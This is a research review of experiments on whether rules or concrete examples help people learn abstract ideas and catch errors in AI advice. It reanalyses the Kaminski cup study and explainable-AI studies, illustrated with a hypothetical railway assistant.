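Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler (2008) made a more sweeping case against concrete examples in *Science*. They taught undergraduates about the mathematical group with three elements. A group is a set with a way of combining any two members to get another member. Moving the brackets in a longer combination must not change the result, one member (the identity) must leave the others unchanged, and every member must have a partner that combines with it to give the identity. For example, the remainders after division by 3 are 0, 1 and 2, and they form a group in which 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. All groups with three elements are the same except for the names of their members.

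Some students learned the system with a flag, a square and a circle, supposedly symbols from an ancient civilisation. Others learned it with measuring cups that were one third full, two thirds full and full, and had to say how much liquid was left over. Two cups that are each two thirds full, for instance, leave one third. Both groups learned rules and saw examples of them, so the experiment compared two kinds of example rather than rules with examples.

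For the transfer test, the students had to work out the rules of a children's game from another country, in which players combined objects such as a vase and a ladybug. They were told that the game worked like the system they had just studied, and they saw four sample combinations. Both groups had done about equally well on the lesson, but students who had learned with symbols scored 76% on the game, compared with 44% for those who had learned with cups. Vladimir Sloutsky said the findings "cast doubt on a long-standing belief in education", according to Ohio State University's *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008).

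De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011) objected in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?* that the game was itself abstract. Nothing about a vase or a ladybug suggests how the two should combine, so these objects are as arbitrary as the flag. They repeated the experiment in Belgium and added a concrete transfer task about pizzas cut into thirds. In *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"*, Trninic, Kapur and Sinha (2019) questioned the original lesson's use of a full cup as the identity, the member that behaves like zero. One third plus two thirds made a full cup, which fits everyday arithmetic but hides that 1 + 2 = 0 in this system. They made an empty cup the identity instead and presented every version as a children's game.

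| Experiment | Learned with | Lesson | Abstract new task | Concrete new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminski and colleagues | Symbols | 80% | 76% | not tested |
| Kaminski and colleagues | Cups | 76% | 44% | not tested |
| De Bock and colleagues | Symbols | 71% and 64% | 75% | 73% |
| De Bock and colleagues | Cups | 77% and 76% | 50% | 84% |
| Trninic and colleagues | Symbols | 70% | 78% | 90% |
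| Trninic and colleagues | Cups | 95% | 73% | 95% |

(The Belgian rows have two lesson scores because separate groups took the two transfer tasks.)

The Belgian results confirm the original finding but also limit it. Students who had learned with cups did badly on the vase and the ladybug but better than anyone else on the pizzas. Students who had learned with symbols scored nearly the same on both tasks, which would make symbols the safer choice for someone who doesn't know what the next task will look like.

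With the better cups, the advantage of symbols disappeared. The difference on the abstract task could easily have been chance, and the cups' small lead on the concrete task depended on whether the analysis included a few outlying students. A last test on remainders after division by 5 also slightly favoured the cups, at 78% to 70%, but that result was similarly fragile. Trninic and colleagues changed both the cup and the cover stories, so we can't tell which change mattered, though they suspect the cup. On this evidence, Kaminski and colleagues had found a problem with one concrete example, which included a detail that suggested the wrong structure. An example of a model error can also include a misleading detail.

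### Starting concrete and removing the detail

One proposed compromise is concreteness fading, in which a lesson starts with a concrete case and gradually replaces it with symbols. The concrete case gives learners something they understand, and the later steps are meant to separate the idea from the details of that case.

Evidence on combining concrete and abstract material is mixed. Kaminski's team found that students given only abstract material did better than students given both, according to *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine. McNeil and Fyfe (2012) reached the opposite result with materials from the same research. Their undergraduates learned from meaningful pictures, from symbols, or from pictures that faded into symbols, and took transfer tests immediately, a week later and three weeks later. The fading group did best. The gradual change may explain the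 difference, since presenting two kinds of example in one lesson doesn't by itself show learners how the two correspond.

An overseer at the railway might first read the refund failure in full, then the same failure without the passenger's details, and finally a general statement about time limits. This seems worth trying, but the mathematics experiments didn't ask anyone to look for errors.

### Knowing a rule without seeing that it applies

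Rules can fail even when people remember them perfectly. Micallef and Newton (2022), in *The Use of Concrete Examples Enhances the Learning of Abstract Concepts*, taught five ideas from psychology to 170 students who were not studying the subject. One was deindividuation, in which losing their sense of individuality weakens people's usual restraint. Half the students read each definition six times. The other half read each definition once alone and then five more times, each time with a different example.

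Afterwards, both groups could pick out about 3.6 of the five definitions. But when asked to name the idea behind 25 new cases, the definitions group got 12.2 right and the examples group got 14.3. The difference was modest and only just statistically significant, and part of it may be because the examples group spent longer on the study. The result agrees with the 2015 experiment by Rawson and colleagues that the study replicated. The two groups would have scored about the same on a quiz on the written guidance, so a railway that tests its new overseers this way could miss the difference.

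David Brown (1992) found that a principle with supporting examples may not help physics students who already hold a misconception. Similarly, an overseer who is convinced that the assistant never gets numbers wrong might treat a sample failure as a fluke.

### Confidence after a good lesson

People who learn from examples may also misjudge how much they have learned. Doing well in a lesson can make them confident, but scores from the cup experiments suggest that it can be a poor guide to how they will do on a different task. If Kaminski's students had expected to do as well on the game as in the lesson, those who learned with cups would have been overconfident by 32 percentage points and those who learned with symbols by 4. In the experiment with the empty cup, students with the same expectation would have been overconfident by 22 points on the abstract task if they had learned with cups,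 and underconfident by 8 if they had learned with symbols.

Those calculations show what students might have expected, but they don't measure what the students believed. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns more generally that performance during training poorly predicts performance months later or on altered tasks. A direct test would ask people to predict their scores after studying either examples or definitions, and compare the predictions with the results. Micallef and Newton had the right two groups for this but didn't collect confidence ratings. Examples may plausibly raise confidence more than definitions do, relative to what people have learned, but this has not been established.

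### Predictions for overseers

These experiments suggest that examples should help most with errors that look like the ones shown, while rules should help most with errors that look different but have the same cause. The railway could test this if its assistant often misstates time limits. Some overseers would study examples of refund failures, and others would study the rule that they should check any time limit because the assistant often gets these wrong. Both groups would then judge the same new answers.

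| New answer | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Wrong, about a refund after a delay | More hits after examples |
| Wrong, about the waiting time for a taxi after a missed connection | More hits after the rule |
| Right, about a refund after a delay | More false alarms after examples |
| Right, about the waiting time for a taxi after a missed connection | More false alarms after the rule, if overseers flag time limits without checking them |

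The test needs the correct refund answers because they would show whether examples had only made overseers warier of refunds. The railway would need to calculate $d'$ separately for refund and taxi questions, since an average over both could hide opposite effects.

The prediction about examples has the better support. In the algebra experiment, the example helped a great deal on the matching problem, but after that the procedures did about as well as the example and never clearly better. Rules may do better in oversight, where a person has to notice an error rather than construct a solution. They may also do worse, because an overseer who knows the rule about time limits still has to notice that the taxi question involves a time limit. The prediction about rules would be wrong if overseers who studied only refund failures caught as many of the taxi errors as those who studied the rule, with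 no more false alarms.

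## Direct tests of rules against examples when the AI's advice is wrong

Researchers have also tested rules and examples on screen, beside advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong. Participants can simply accept the AI's answer, as an overseer can. Unlike the railway's warning about refunds, these rules and examples explain why the AI gave a particular piece of advice, and participants have to judge from the explanation whether the advice is sound.

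### Insulin advice with a rule or with past cases

In *Evaluating XAI* (XAI means explainable AI), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked healthy Dutch adults to imagine having type 1 diabetes and choosing an insulin dose before a meal. Each situation listed three factors, such as planned exercise, hours of sleep and the temperature outside. An invented system then advised a higher or lower dose than usual. One group saw the advice with a rule, another with two past cases, and a third on its own. The researchers illustrate the two formats roughly as follows.

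| Format | Explanation of advice to take a lower dose |
|---|---|
| Rule | It is colder than 10 degrees, so the system advises a lower dose. Above 30 degrees, it would have advised a normal dose. |
| Examples | It is 8 degrees, so the system advises a lower dose. It also did so yesterday, at 7 degrees, and was right. At 31 degrees, two months ago, it advised a normal dose and was right again. |

The rule states where the system's advice changes, whereas people who see the examples can only work out that the change comes somewhere between 7 and 31 degrees. The system's advice was right in both past cases, so people also see a small record of good advice each time. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore expected rules to improve understanding and examples to persuade.

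The first experiment tested understanding. Forty-five people, in three groups of 15, saw the system's advice in 18 situations with rules, examples or no explanation. They then had to predict its advice in 30 new situations and name the factor that would decide it. People who had seen rules named the deciding factor more often than either other group. Examples made no detectable difference compared with no explanation (p = .796).

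Neither rules nor examples clearly improved participants' predictions of the AI's advice. Participants said afterwards that they found the explanations hard to apply to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule held. The situations may also have been too intuitive to leave much room for improvement, since people without explanations already named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

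People who saw rules also rated their own understanding of the system higher than people without explanations did (p = .001), though not significantly higher than people who saw examples (p = .072). Rules did teach people something, but these ratings were a poor guide to how much they had learned. The ratings were uncorrelated with how well people predicted the advice (−0.007) and at most weakly correlated with how well they named the deciding factor (0.19).

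One of the published statistics is almost certainly a misprint. Van der Waa and colleagues report the same F value, 14.816, for naming the factor and for predicting the advice, but the p-value is below .001 for naming and .264 for predicting. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and a p-value of .264 corresponds to an F of about 1.4 for groups of this size. If the F value for prediction were right, the formats would have had a large effect on prediction. Van der Waa and colleagues treat that effect as absent in the rest of the article, so the F value is probably the mistake.

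### Following the advice more often without deciding better

The second experiment used 45 new people and a system that made systematic errors because some of its limits were wrong. For example, people needed a lower dose if they planned to exercise for more than 17 minutes, but the system advised one only above 20 minutes. A rule stating the system's limit could expose this error to someone who knew the correct limit, but participants had to learn the correct limits from feedback on 18 practice decisions, in which the advice was wrong six times. They then made 30 decisions without feedback, and the advice was again wrong a third of the time.

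People followed the AI's advice more often when it came with rules (p = .049) or examples (p < .001) than when it came with no explanation. Examples seemed somewhat more persuasive than rules, but the difference was not significant (p = .068). Neither format clearly helped people make correct decisions more often (p = .192), although the examples group did slightly better than the others.

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that both rules and examples persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. They don't report agreement with right and wrong advice separately, but some arithmetic shows why the conclusion is plausible. Of the 30 pieces of advice, 20 were right and 10 were wrong. Suppose an explanation leads someone to follow six more pieces of advice without changing her number of correct decisions. Because there were only two doses to choose from, following right advice adds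 a correct decision and following wrong advice removes one, so three of the six must have been right and three wrong. Those three are 15% of all the right advice but 30% of all the wrong advice. Correct decisions rose slightly in the real experiment, so more than half of the extra advice people followed may have been right.

The result for rules is fragile. One person in that group followed only 10 of the 30 pieces of advice, and van der Waa and colleagues report their analysis without this person because including them changed the outcome. There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, since this person must have rejected at least 10 pieces of advice that were right. But some real overseers are that stubborn, and with a p-value of .049, even a small change in the data could make the result non-significant.

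The groups were also small, with 15 people in each. An experiment of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation. The p-value of .068 is therefore weak evidence that rules and examples are equally persuasive, and the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in decisions.

Using healthy volunteers avoided differences in what patients already know or wrongly believe about diabetes, but it limits how far the results apply to patients. Someone who has managed her own insulin for years might notice an unusual dose without needing an explanation. Sixteen participants across the two experiments had a friend or relative with diabetes, contrary to the entry criteria, but the researchers kept them because they knew no more about the disease than the others. Another limitation is that the researchers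 wrote the explanations themselves, so participants always saw a clear account of the factor that mattered. Software-generated explanations may be less reliable.

Participants' ratings of how well they could tell right advice from wrong did not correlate significantly with the number of correct decisions they made (a correlation of 0.15). They also overestimated the system's accuracy, guessing 74.8% on average when it was 66.7%. In the first experiment, where the system was always right but participants got no feedback, the average guess was 75.2%. Seeing the system fail in six of 18 practice decisions therefore seems to have done little to lower their estimates of its accuracy.

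### Handwritten digits and online reviews

In 2023, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues ran two much larger experiments (*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*). They asked 659 people to identify a handwritten digit and 665 others to judge whether an online review was good, average or bad. Each person made one decision, with the AI's answer on screen. The digit model was right about 99% of the time in testing and the review model about 78%, but the researchers selected cases so that half of the answers shown were wrong.

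In Cau and colleagues' study, the inductive format showed examples (the three training items most similar to the current one), and the abductive format highlighted features. The deductive format was meant to represent rules, but it did not use if-then statements. For digits, it was a generated sentence, such as one describing a 1 as a straight line. For reviews, it was a table of the words that weighed most for or against each rating, which is closer to feature highlights than to a rule. The digit experiment therefore only loosely tests rules against examples, and the review experiment hardly tests rules.

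Examples did the most harm when the digit model was confident and wrong. The odds that a person answered correctly were then about an eighth of the odds without an explanation. When the model was confident, the odds that people agreed with it were also about four times as high if they saw examples as if they saw a sentence, counting right and wrong answers together.

If the model misreads an untidy 4 as a 9, the examples will be three 9s that resemble it, which could make 9 seem reasonable. The railway's assistant could mislead an overseer in the same way. If it often gives the wrong time limit for refunds, its most similar past answers may contain the same wrong limit, and showing them beside a new answer would make the error look like settled policy.

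Cau and colleagues conclude that examples were the most persuasive format for both digits and reviews, even when the AI was wrong. Their review results support this less well, because examples raised agreement with the AI only when the model was uncertain, and the table of words raised agreement nearly as much. No format clearly affected how often people judged the reviews correctly.

The digit result also has a design weakness, because each format used different digits, with only one for each combination of difficulty, model confidence and correctness. The finding about examples beside confident errors therefore rests on two images seen by roughly 40 people. People who read sentences saw two other images. If a digit shown with examples was especially misleading, it may have caused part of the harm.

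The explanations did little to reveal when the AI was unsure. Across both experiments, people who saw an explanation thought the AI was very confident in about 85% of cases when its uncertainty was low and about 78% when it was high. Many people who felt very confident in their own answers were also wrong, including 211 of 284 on difficult reviews and 92 of 215 on difficult digits. These figures exaggerate ordinary overconfidence, because the researchers classed an item as difficult only if at most about 40% of people in a pilot study got it right.

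### Share prices

Another experiment from the same year used actual rules. In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues asked 184 people with little or no trading experience to buy, sell or hold shares. An AI predicted whether each price would rise or fall over the next seven days and displayed its confidence. It was about 71% accurate in testing, but half of its predictions in the experiment were again wrong. Participants made four decisions, one with each of three kinds of explanation and one without any, and earned 50 pence for each correct decision.

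The examples were the three most similar past dates, with the share price, several market indicators and the AI's prediction for each date. The rules listed the conditions behind the AI's prediction, such as an indicator being above a certain value.

When the AI was confident, 50.5% of decisions were correct with rules and 43.0% with examples; random guessing would have been right about half the time. Cau and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that rules work better than examples when the AI is confident. But their significance tests compared each format with a condition that had no explanation, not rules with examples. Each percentage is based on only about 90 decisions, so the 7.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

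How people responded to wrong predictions matters more for oversight. Cau and colleagues publish only a few of the relevant percentages, but the others can be calculated from their regression coefficients.

| Format | Confident AI: followed right advice | Confident AI: followed wrong advice | Unconfident AI: followed right advice | Unconfident AI: followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 39% | 63% | 46% | 37% |
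| Examples | 39% | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| Rules | 55% | 54% | 39% | 55% |

When the AI was confident and wrong, people followed it about equally often with examples and with rules. Rules had an advantage only because people accepted right advice more often with them. Even so, people accepted right and wrong advice at nearly the same rate, so their sensitivity to errors was close to zero. When the AI was unconfident, people agreed with wrong advice more often and right advice less often with rules than with examples. In these cases, people did best with no explanation, at 52.4% correct.

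The percentages in the table are based on an average of about 46 decisions each, so most differences of less than about 20 points could be chance. These results can't establish that rules are harmful when the AI is unconfident, but they show no sign that rules helped people catch errors.

The task was probably too hard for these participants. Someone who doesn't know how the indicators relate to prices can understand a rule and still have no grounds for rejecting it. An overseer at the railway who reads that the assistant refuses refunds below 60 minutes can check that number against the company's terms, but a novice trader has no similar reference.

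### Loan applications

A newer experiment by Cau and Spano (2025), *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, tested both formats on loan decisions. It divided 288 people among six conditions: no AI, AI advice without an explanation, and AI advice with one of four kinds of explanation. Participants accepted or rejected eight applications with feedback, then eight more without it. They learned that the AI had been about 83% accurate in testing, but it was right on only five of the eight applications in each round.

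The examples were the three most similar past applicants, shown with the AI's prediction for each and with their differences from the current applicant highlighted. Each rule listed conditions under which the AI nearly always makes the same prediction. People also saw how reliably each rule predicted the AI's output and what share of applications it covered. A rule with 95% precision can still describe a mistake, because precision here measures how often the rule matches the AI's prediction, not whether the applicant repaid.

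The accuracy of people's decisions did not differ significantly between any two conditions, so the experiment did not show that either rules or examples work better. Cau and Spano consider another format, counterfactuals, the most promising. These are altered versions of the application that would have led the AI to the opposite decision. Counterfactuals increased people's reliance on the AI when its predictions were correct, but their apparent benefit to overall accuracy did not meet the study's threshold for significance.

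The AI's displayed confidence had a much clearer effect. The odds of people agreeing with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high, and people also found those decisions easier. Confidence was a poor guide because the researchers had set up the cases so that the AI was right on two of the four high-confidence applications and three of the four low-confidence ones. Yet people ranked the explanations as more important to their decisions than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Asking overseers which information they rely on may therefore give misleading answers.

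Cau and Spano also describe the earlier trading experiment as evidence that people relied more on a confident but wrong AI with examples than with rules. The rates of agreement with wrong advice in that experiment, 53% and 54%, don't support this.

### Agreement in short sessions

These experiments measure whether people's decisions match the AI's advice. Participants didn't answer before seeing the advice, so we can't calculate relative self-reliance. The groups without explanations show how often people agree with the advice alone, but we can't tell from them which individuals an explanation persuaded.

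The sessions were also brief. After any practice, people made 30 decisions about insulin, one about a digit or review, four about shares, or eight about loans, depending on the study. That is too few to show whether an overseer stops reading explanations after a month or gradually learns which ones accompany errors. Van der Waa and colleagues note that examples especially may need a longer learning period, because people have to work out the system's limits from several cases.

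The advice was wrong in between a third and a half of cases, far more often than most organisations would tolerate. An overseer whose system is wrong once in 50 answers has more reason to accept its answers, and may look less closely at any explanation. Nearly all the participants were also new to the task. An experienced loan officer might recognise a bad rule immediately, or similar past applicants might prompt useful memories of how those loans turned out.

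None of the formats showed people an example of a known AI failure or gave them a rule about where the AI tends to be wrong. The past insulin cases were successes, and the similar shares and loan applications came with the AI's predictions, whether or not those had been right. People did learn of some failures from feedback in the insulin and loan practice rounds, but every group received that feedback. The persuasive effect of examples may therefore come from showing cases that support the AI's answer. An overseer who saw the railway's old refund failure beside a new refund answer might well become more suspicious instead.

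## When similar cases help people reject wrong advice, and when they do not

Most experiments on examples compare them with feature highlights rather than rules, so they can't show whether an overseer would do better with an example or a rule. But their results differ on how well examples work, and the differences help identify what makes an example useful. One of the experiments also comes close to showing people a past model failure alongside new advice.

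### Two experiments that disagree

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud while they used a model's predictions. Half judged whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, from details such as age, occupation and working hours. The other half guessed someone's profession from an online biography. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's predictions, eight shown with feature highlights and eight with examples. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on 10 of the 16.

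The examples were the two cases in the model's training data that most resembled the current case, known as its nearest neighbours. People saw the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

| Task | Correct alone | Correct with highlights | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With examples, people were more accurate than the model and than they were without help. They can't have done this just by copying the true answer of the nearest neighbour, which would have scored about 63% on incomes and 60% on professions. Their preferences were a poor guide to what helped them, since seven of the 11 people who preferred highlights did better with examples.

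Casolin and colleagues found no such benefit. Their 274 participants identified birds in 12 photos and could look at a reference picture of each species. They answered, saw a model's suggestion and answered again. The model was right on seven of the 12 photos. One group saw only the suggestion, and the others also saw highlights, two similar photos, or both.

| Help beside the suggestion | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy | Rise in confidence (5-point scale) |
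|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% | 0.21 |
| Highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% | 0.18 |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% | 0.19 |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% | 0.18 |

Compared with the suggestion alone, adding examples raised relative AI reliance by about 8 percentage points and lowered relative self-reliance by about 10. People accepted more of the corrections they needed, but they also gave up more answers that had been right. The examples seem to have made people more willing to accept advice without helping them tell right advice from wrong, which explains why final accuracy barely changed. Confidence rose by about the same small amount in every group, so the examples did not make people feel any surer than the suggestion alone did.

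Casolin and colleagues found a statistically significant fall in self-reliance when they pooled the two groups that saw examples and compared them with the group that saw only the suggestion. The difference between examples and highlights was not significant. So the two experiments don't directly contradict each other, but an overseer's employer would draw opposite conclusions from them.

### What happened when the neighbours were failures

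Chen and colleagues did not include a group that saw predictions without explanations, so the only baseline is the answers people gave on their own. Adding up the counts they published shows where the improvement came from.

When the model was wrong, people got 38 of 78 decisions right alone and then 34 with examples. With highlights, the number fell from 31 to 16. When the model was right, examples raised the number of correct decisions from 88 to 114 out of 130, and highlights raised it from 95 to 114. So examples helped people when the advice was right and hurt them little when it was wrong, but did not make them better at catching errors than they were alone. With highlights, the losses from wrong advice cancelled most of the gains from right advice.

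The same counts can be split by how the model had done on the two neighbours.

| Neighbours the model got wrong | New prediction wrong: decisions | Right alone | Right with examples | New prediction right: decisions | Right alone | Right with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 23 | 15 | 20 | 0 | – | – |
| One | 22 | 10 | 5 | 37 | 22 | 27 |
| Neither | 33 | 13 | 9 | 93 | 66 | 87 |

The similar cases seem to have helped people catch errors only when the model had been wrong on both of them. In those instances, its new prediction was always wrong too, and people did better than they had alone. On the other 55 wrong predictions, they did worse, making 14 correct decisions compared with 23 alone.

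These are small numbers from 26 people who each made several of the decisions, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. But what people said as they worked fits the pattern. Most people who had first disagreed with a wrong prediction were eager to reject it once they saw that the model had been wrong on both neighbours, and nearly all of them became more confident in their own view. When the model had been wrong on only one neighbour, they compared the cases more carefully, which sometimes helped. One participant rejected the prediction "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did the biographies of both neighbours, who were professors.

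Casolin and colleagues' participants could not get this warning because the researchers left out the neighbours' labels. Highlights contain no such information, and the researchers wanted a fair comparison. For four of the five wrong suggestions, both photos showed the species that the model had wrongly suggested, so they appeared to confirm the suggestion.

In a second task, people had to guess the model's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong and both photos belonged to the suggested species, people who saw examples guessed it about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw only highlights. People can evidently predict a model's suggestion without knowing whether to believe it.

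### How labels can give an error away

Suppose a passenger whose train was 50 minutes late asks the railway's AI assistant for a refund, and the assistant answers that none is due. An overseer checking this answer also sees the three most similar past questions.

| Past question | Assistant's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Train 40 minutes late | No refund | Refund |
| Night train 45 minutes late | No refund | Refund |
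| Train 20 minutes late | No refund | No refund |

Without the last column, the overseer sees three past answers that all agree with the new one. With it, she can also see that the assistant got two of the three wrong, and that both errors involved delays between 30 and 60 minutes, as the new question does.

We can work out roughly how suspicious she should be. The assistant gets 20 answers in every 100 wrong. Suppose its errors cluster, so that each neighbour of a wrong answer has a 60% chance of being a failure too, while each neighbour of a right answer has a 10% chance. (Across all answers, this still makes 20% of neighbours failures.) If the three neighbours are otherwise independent, the chance of exactly two failures is

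$$3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$$

when the new answer is wrong, and

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 = 0.027$$

when it is right. Two failures are therefore 16 times as likely beside a wrong answer. Before she looks at the neighbours, the odds that the answer is wrong are 20 to 80. Multiplying by 16 makes them 4 to 1.

| Failures among the three neighbours | Chance that the new answer is wrong |
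|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 98% |

One failure among the similar cases raises the chance of an error only from 20% to 23%. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' experiment, a single failure appeared beside about 28% of both the wrong and the right predictions.

Like other examples, labelled neighbours can't warn an overseer of random errors. They also work only if someone has found out the correct answers to the past questions and the model failed on some of the stored cases. A model that has memorised its training data will get nearly all of it right, even in areas where it often fails on new cases, so the railway would do better to take the neighbours from old answers that staff have since checked.

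### Similar cases without a warning

Wang and Yin (2021) found no evidence that examples led to better decisions than highlights did. According to Casolin and colleagues, highlights in that experiment helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, but examples did not. Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin used only examples that the model had predicted correctly. People always saw one example with the same predicted outcome as the current case and one with a different predicted outcome, but neither showed a model error. The result fits the idea that examples help people reject wrong advice when they show the model's failures, though the two experiments differed in other ways too.

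According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, examples helped people identify wrong advice in a study by Humer and colleagues (2022) that used images, while highlights had no significant effect. The use of photos alone may therefore not explain why Casolin and colleagues' results differed from those of Chen and colleagues, who used text and tables.

Results may vary across image experiments partly because the effect of similar examples depends heavily on whether they agree with the model. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* with 136 people, 83 of whom they classed as experts based on a short bird identification test. Everyone identified 12 birds, first alone and then with a suggestion that was right half the time. About half the participants also saw the three most similar training photos, again without species names.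 Sometimes all three photos showed the suggested species, and sometimes at least two did not.

(Morrison and colleagues call these explanations "correct" and "incorrect". A "correct" explanation in this sense matches the model's suggestion, so it can support a wrong answer.)

Experts who had first answered correctly kept their answer after a wrong suggestion 57% of the time if the photos conflicted with the suggestion, but only 29% of the time if the photos matched it. Experts can supply some of the missing labels because they can name the birds in the photos. Non-experts, who averaged 39% on the test compared with the experts' 84%, showed no significant difference between the two conditions.

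Conflicting photos also made people doubt correct suggestions. When the photos conflicted with a correct suggestion, relative AI reliance was 26 percentage points lower among non-experts and 16 points lower among experts, though the difference for experts was only weakly significant (p = 0.10). The researchers had made conflicting photos equally common beside correct and wrong suggestions, so a conflict did not indicate an error. In a working system it might, and the experts' suspicion would then be more useful.

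### Wrong reasons for a right answer

Other participants in that experiment read generated descriptions, such as a sentence about a yellow belly and black stripes. When the suggested species was wrong, whether the description fitted it made no significant difference to experts' self-reliance. A later experiment examined how faulty text affects people when the advice is correct.

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify photos of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The AI's answer was always right. Some people saw an explanation that described the right style, and others saw one that gave features of the wrong styles. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without help.

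| Help during the main task | Correct during the main task | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

People who read wrong explanations did worse during the main task than people who read correct ones. Those who read wrong explanations could open a description of each style at any time, but they usually accepted the right answer along with the wrong reason for it. An overseer who must also approve the assistant's reasons might therefore approve many bad ones.

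Spitzer and colleagues describe a lasting "misinformation effect", but the evidence for it is mixed. They predicted that people who had read wrong explanations would do worse afterwards than the other groups. Instead, those people scored about the same as people who had seen only the answers, and 12 points higher than people who had received no help. But they wrote poorer descriptions of the three styles than people who had seen only the answers (54.6% compared with 62.4%, p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests).

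The AI never gave a wrong answer, so the experiment didn't measure error detection. It also used no examples. The explanations stated general features of a style, so they were somewhat like rules. A false rule is as risky for an overseer as a misleading example.

### Whether people look

Thinking aloud may also have helped Chen and colleagues' participants, because it is harder to skip the similar cases when talking through a decision than when taking an online survey in silence. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility, and Casolin and colleagues suggest that examples may need a prompt like thinking aloud to work.

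Attention can't be the whole explanation, because the same people also thought aloud when they had highlights, yet accepted far more wrong predictions. But they may have needed both the labels and a reason to read them. They were also unusually well prepared to see what a neighbour the model had got wrong implied, since 73% had graduate degrees and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. Chen and colleagues mention another experiment in which examples led to less overreliance than highlights did. It used typical members of each category instead of nearest neighbours, and people also had to rate how similar these examples were to the current case, which would have forced them to look at the examples.

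An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing one group neighbours with labels and another group neighbours without them, and asking half of each group to think aloud. If the labels make the difference, they should also help people who work in silence.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that people decide whether to check an answer by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. They argue that many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task. In five studies with 731 people, they used mazes to vary this effort. Each maze had four possible exits. A simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time in most of the studies, chose one and showed its route as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

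In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw the route drawn on the maze and half saw only the suggested exit.

| Maze | Estimated reduction in overreliance from the drawn route | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The estimates are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. The drawn route clearly reduced overreliance only on the largest mazes, which take people longest to solve on their own.

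People on the medium and large mazes accepted more wrong answers when the explanation was a list of moves, such as "left, up, right", than when it was a drawn route. The list contained the same information, but they had to trace it through the maze themselves. Overreliance fell to zero when the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, though only 15 people saw this version. In a study of 114 people, overreliance was also lower when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

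Labels on neighbours could work for the same reason. They let an overseer see two failures at a glance. Without them, she would have to look up the refund terms to find out whether the assistant was right in the 40-minute case, and she might as well look up the terms for the new question instead. This would also explain why a similar bird without a name is of little use to a beginner, who finds it as hard to identify as the bird in question.

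A maze route that passes through a wall proves that the AI is wrong, whereas its failures on similar cases only make an error likely. Easy checking reduces overreliance in the mazes because the check is conclusive. If an explanation is easy to read but only supports the AI's answer, as two matching photos do, people may read it carefully and still be misled.

### Showing the case against the advice

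If people accept wrong advice because everything on the screen supports it, another remedy is to show evidence on both sides. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues tested this in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), using reports of illegal social media posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report such posts, and users must explain why a post is illegal. The study had 450 participants, all living in Germany. Each read 12 posts, two of which broke German criminal law, and had to pick the provision that applied.

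A third of the participants had no AI. Another third used an ordinary assistant, which highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it. The rest used an assistant that listed arguments for and against the candidate provisions without recommending any. Each assistant was right about one of the two illegal posts and wrong about the other.

| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
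|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

The gain on wrong advice was large, at 28 points, and was greatest when the AI favoured a provision close to the correct one. The 4.7-point loss on right advice could easily be chance, but the experiment couldn't rule out a real loss. If we take both numbers at face value, arguments on both sides produce more correct reports overall only if the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. They would therefore be worth using with the railway's assistant, which is wrong in 20% of cases, but not with a system that is wrong in 2%, unless a missed error did much more harm than a false alarm.

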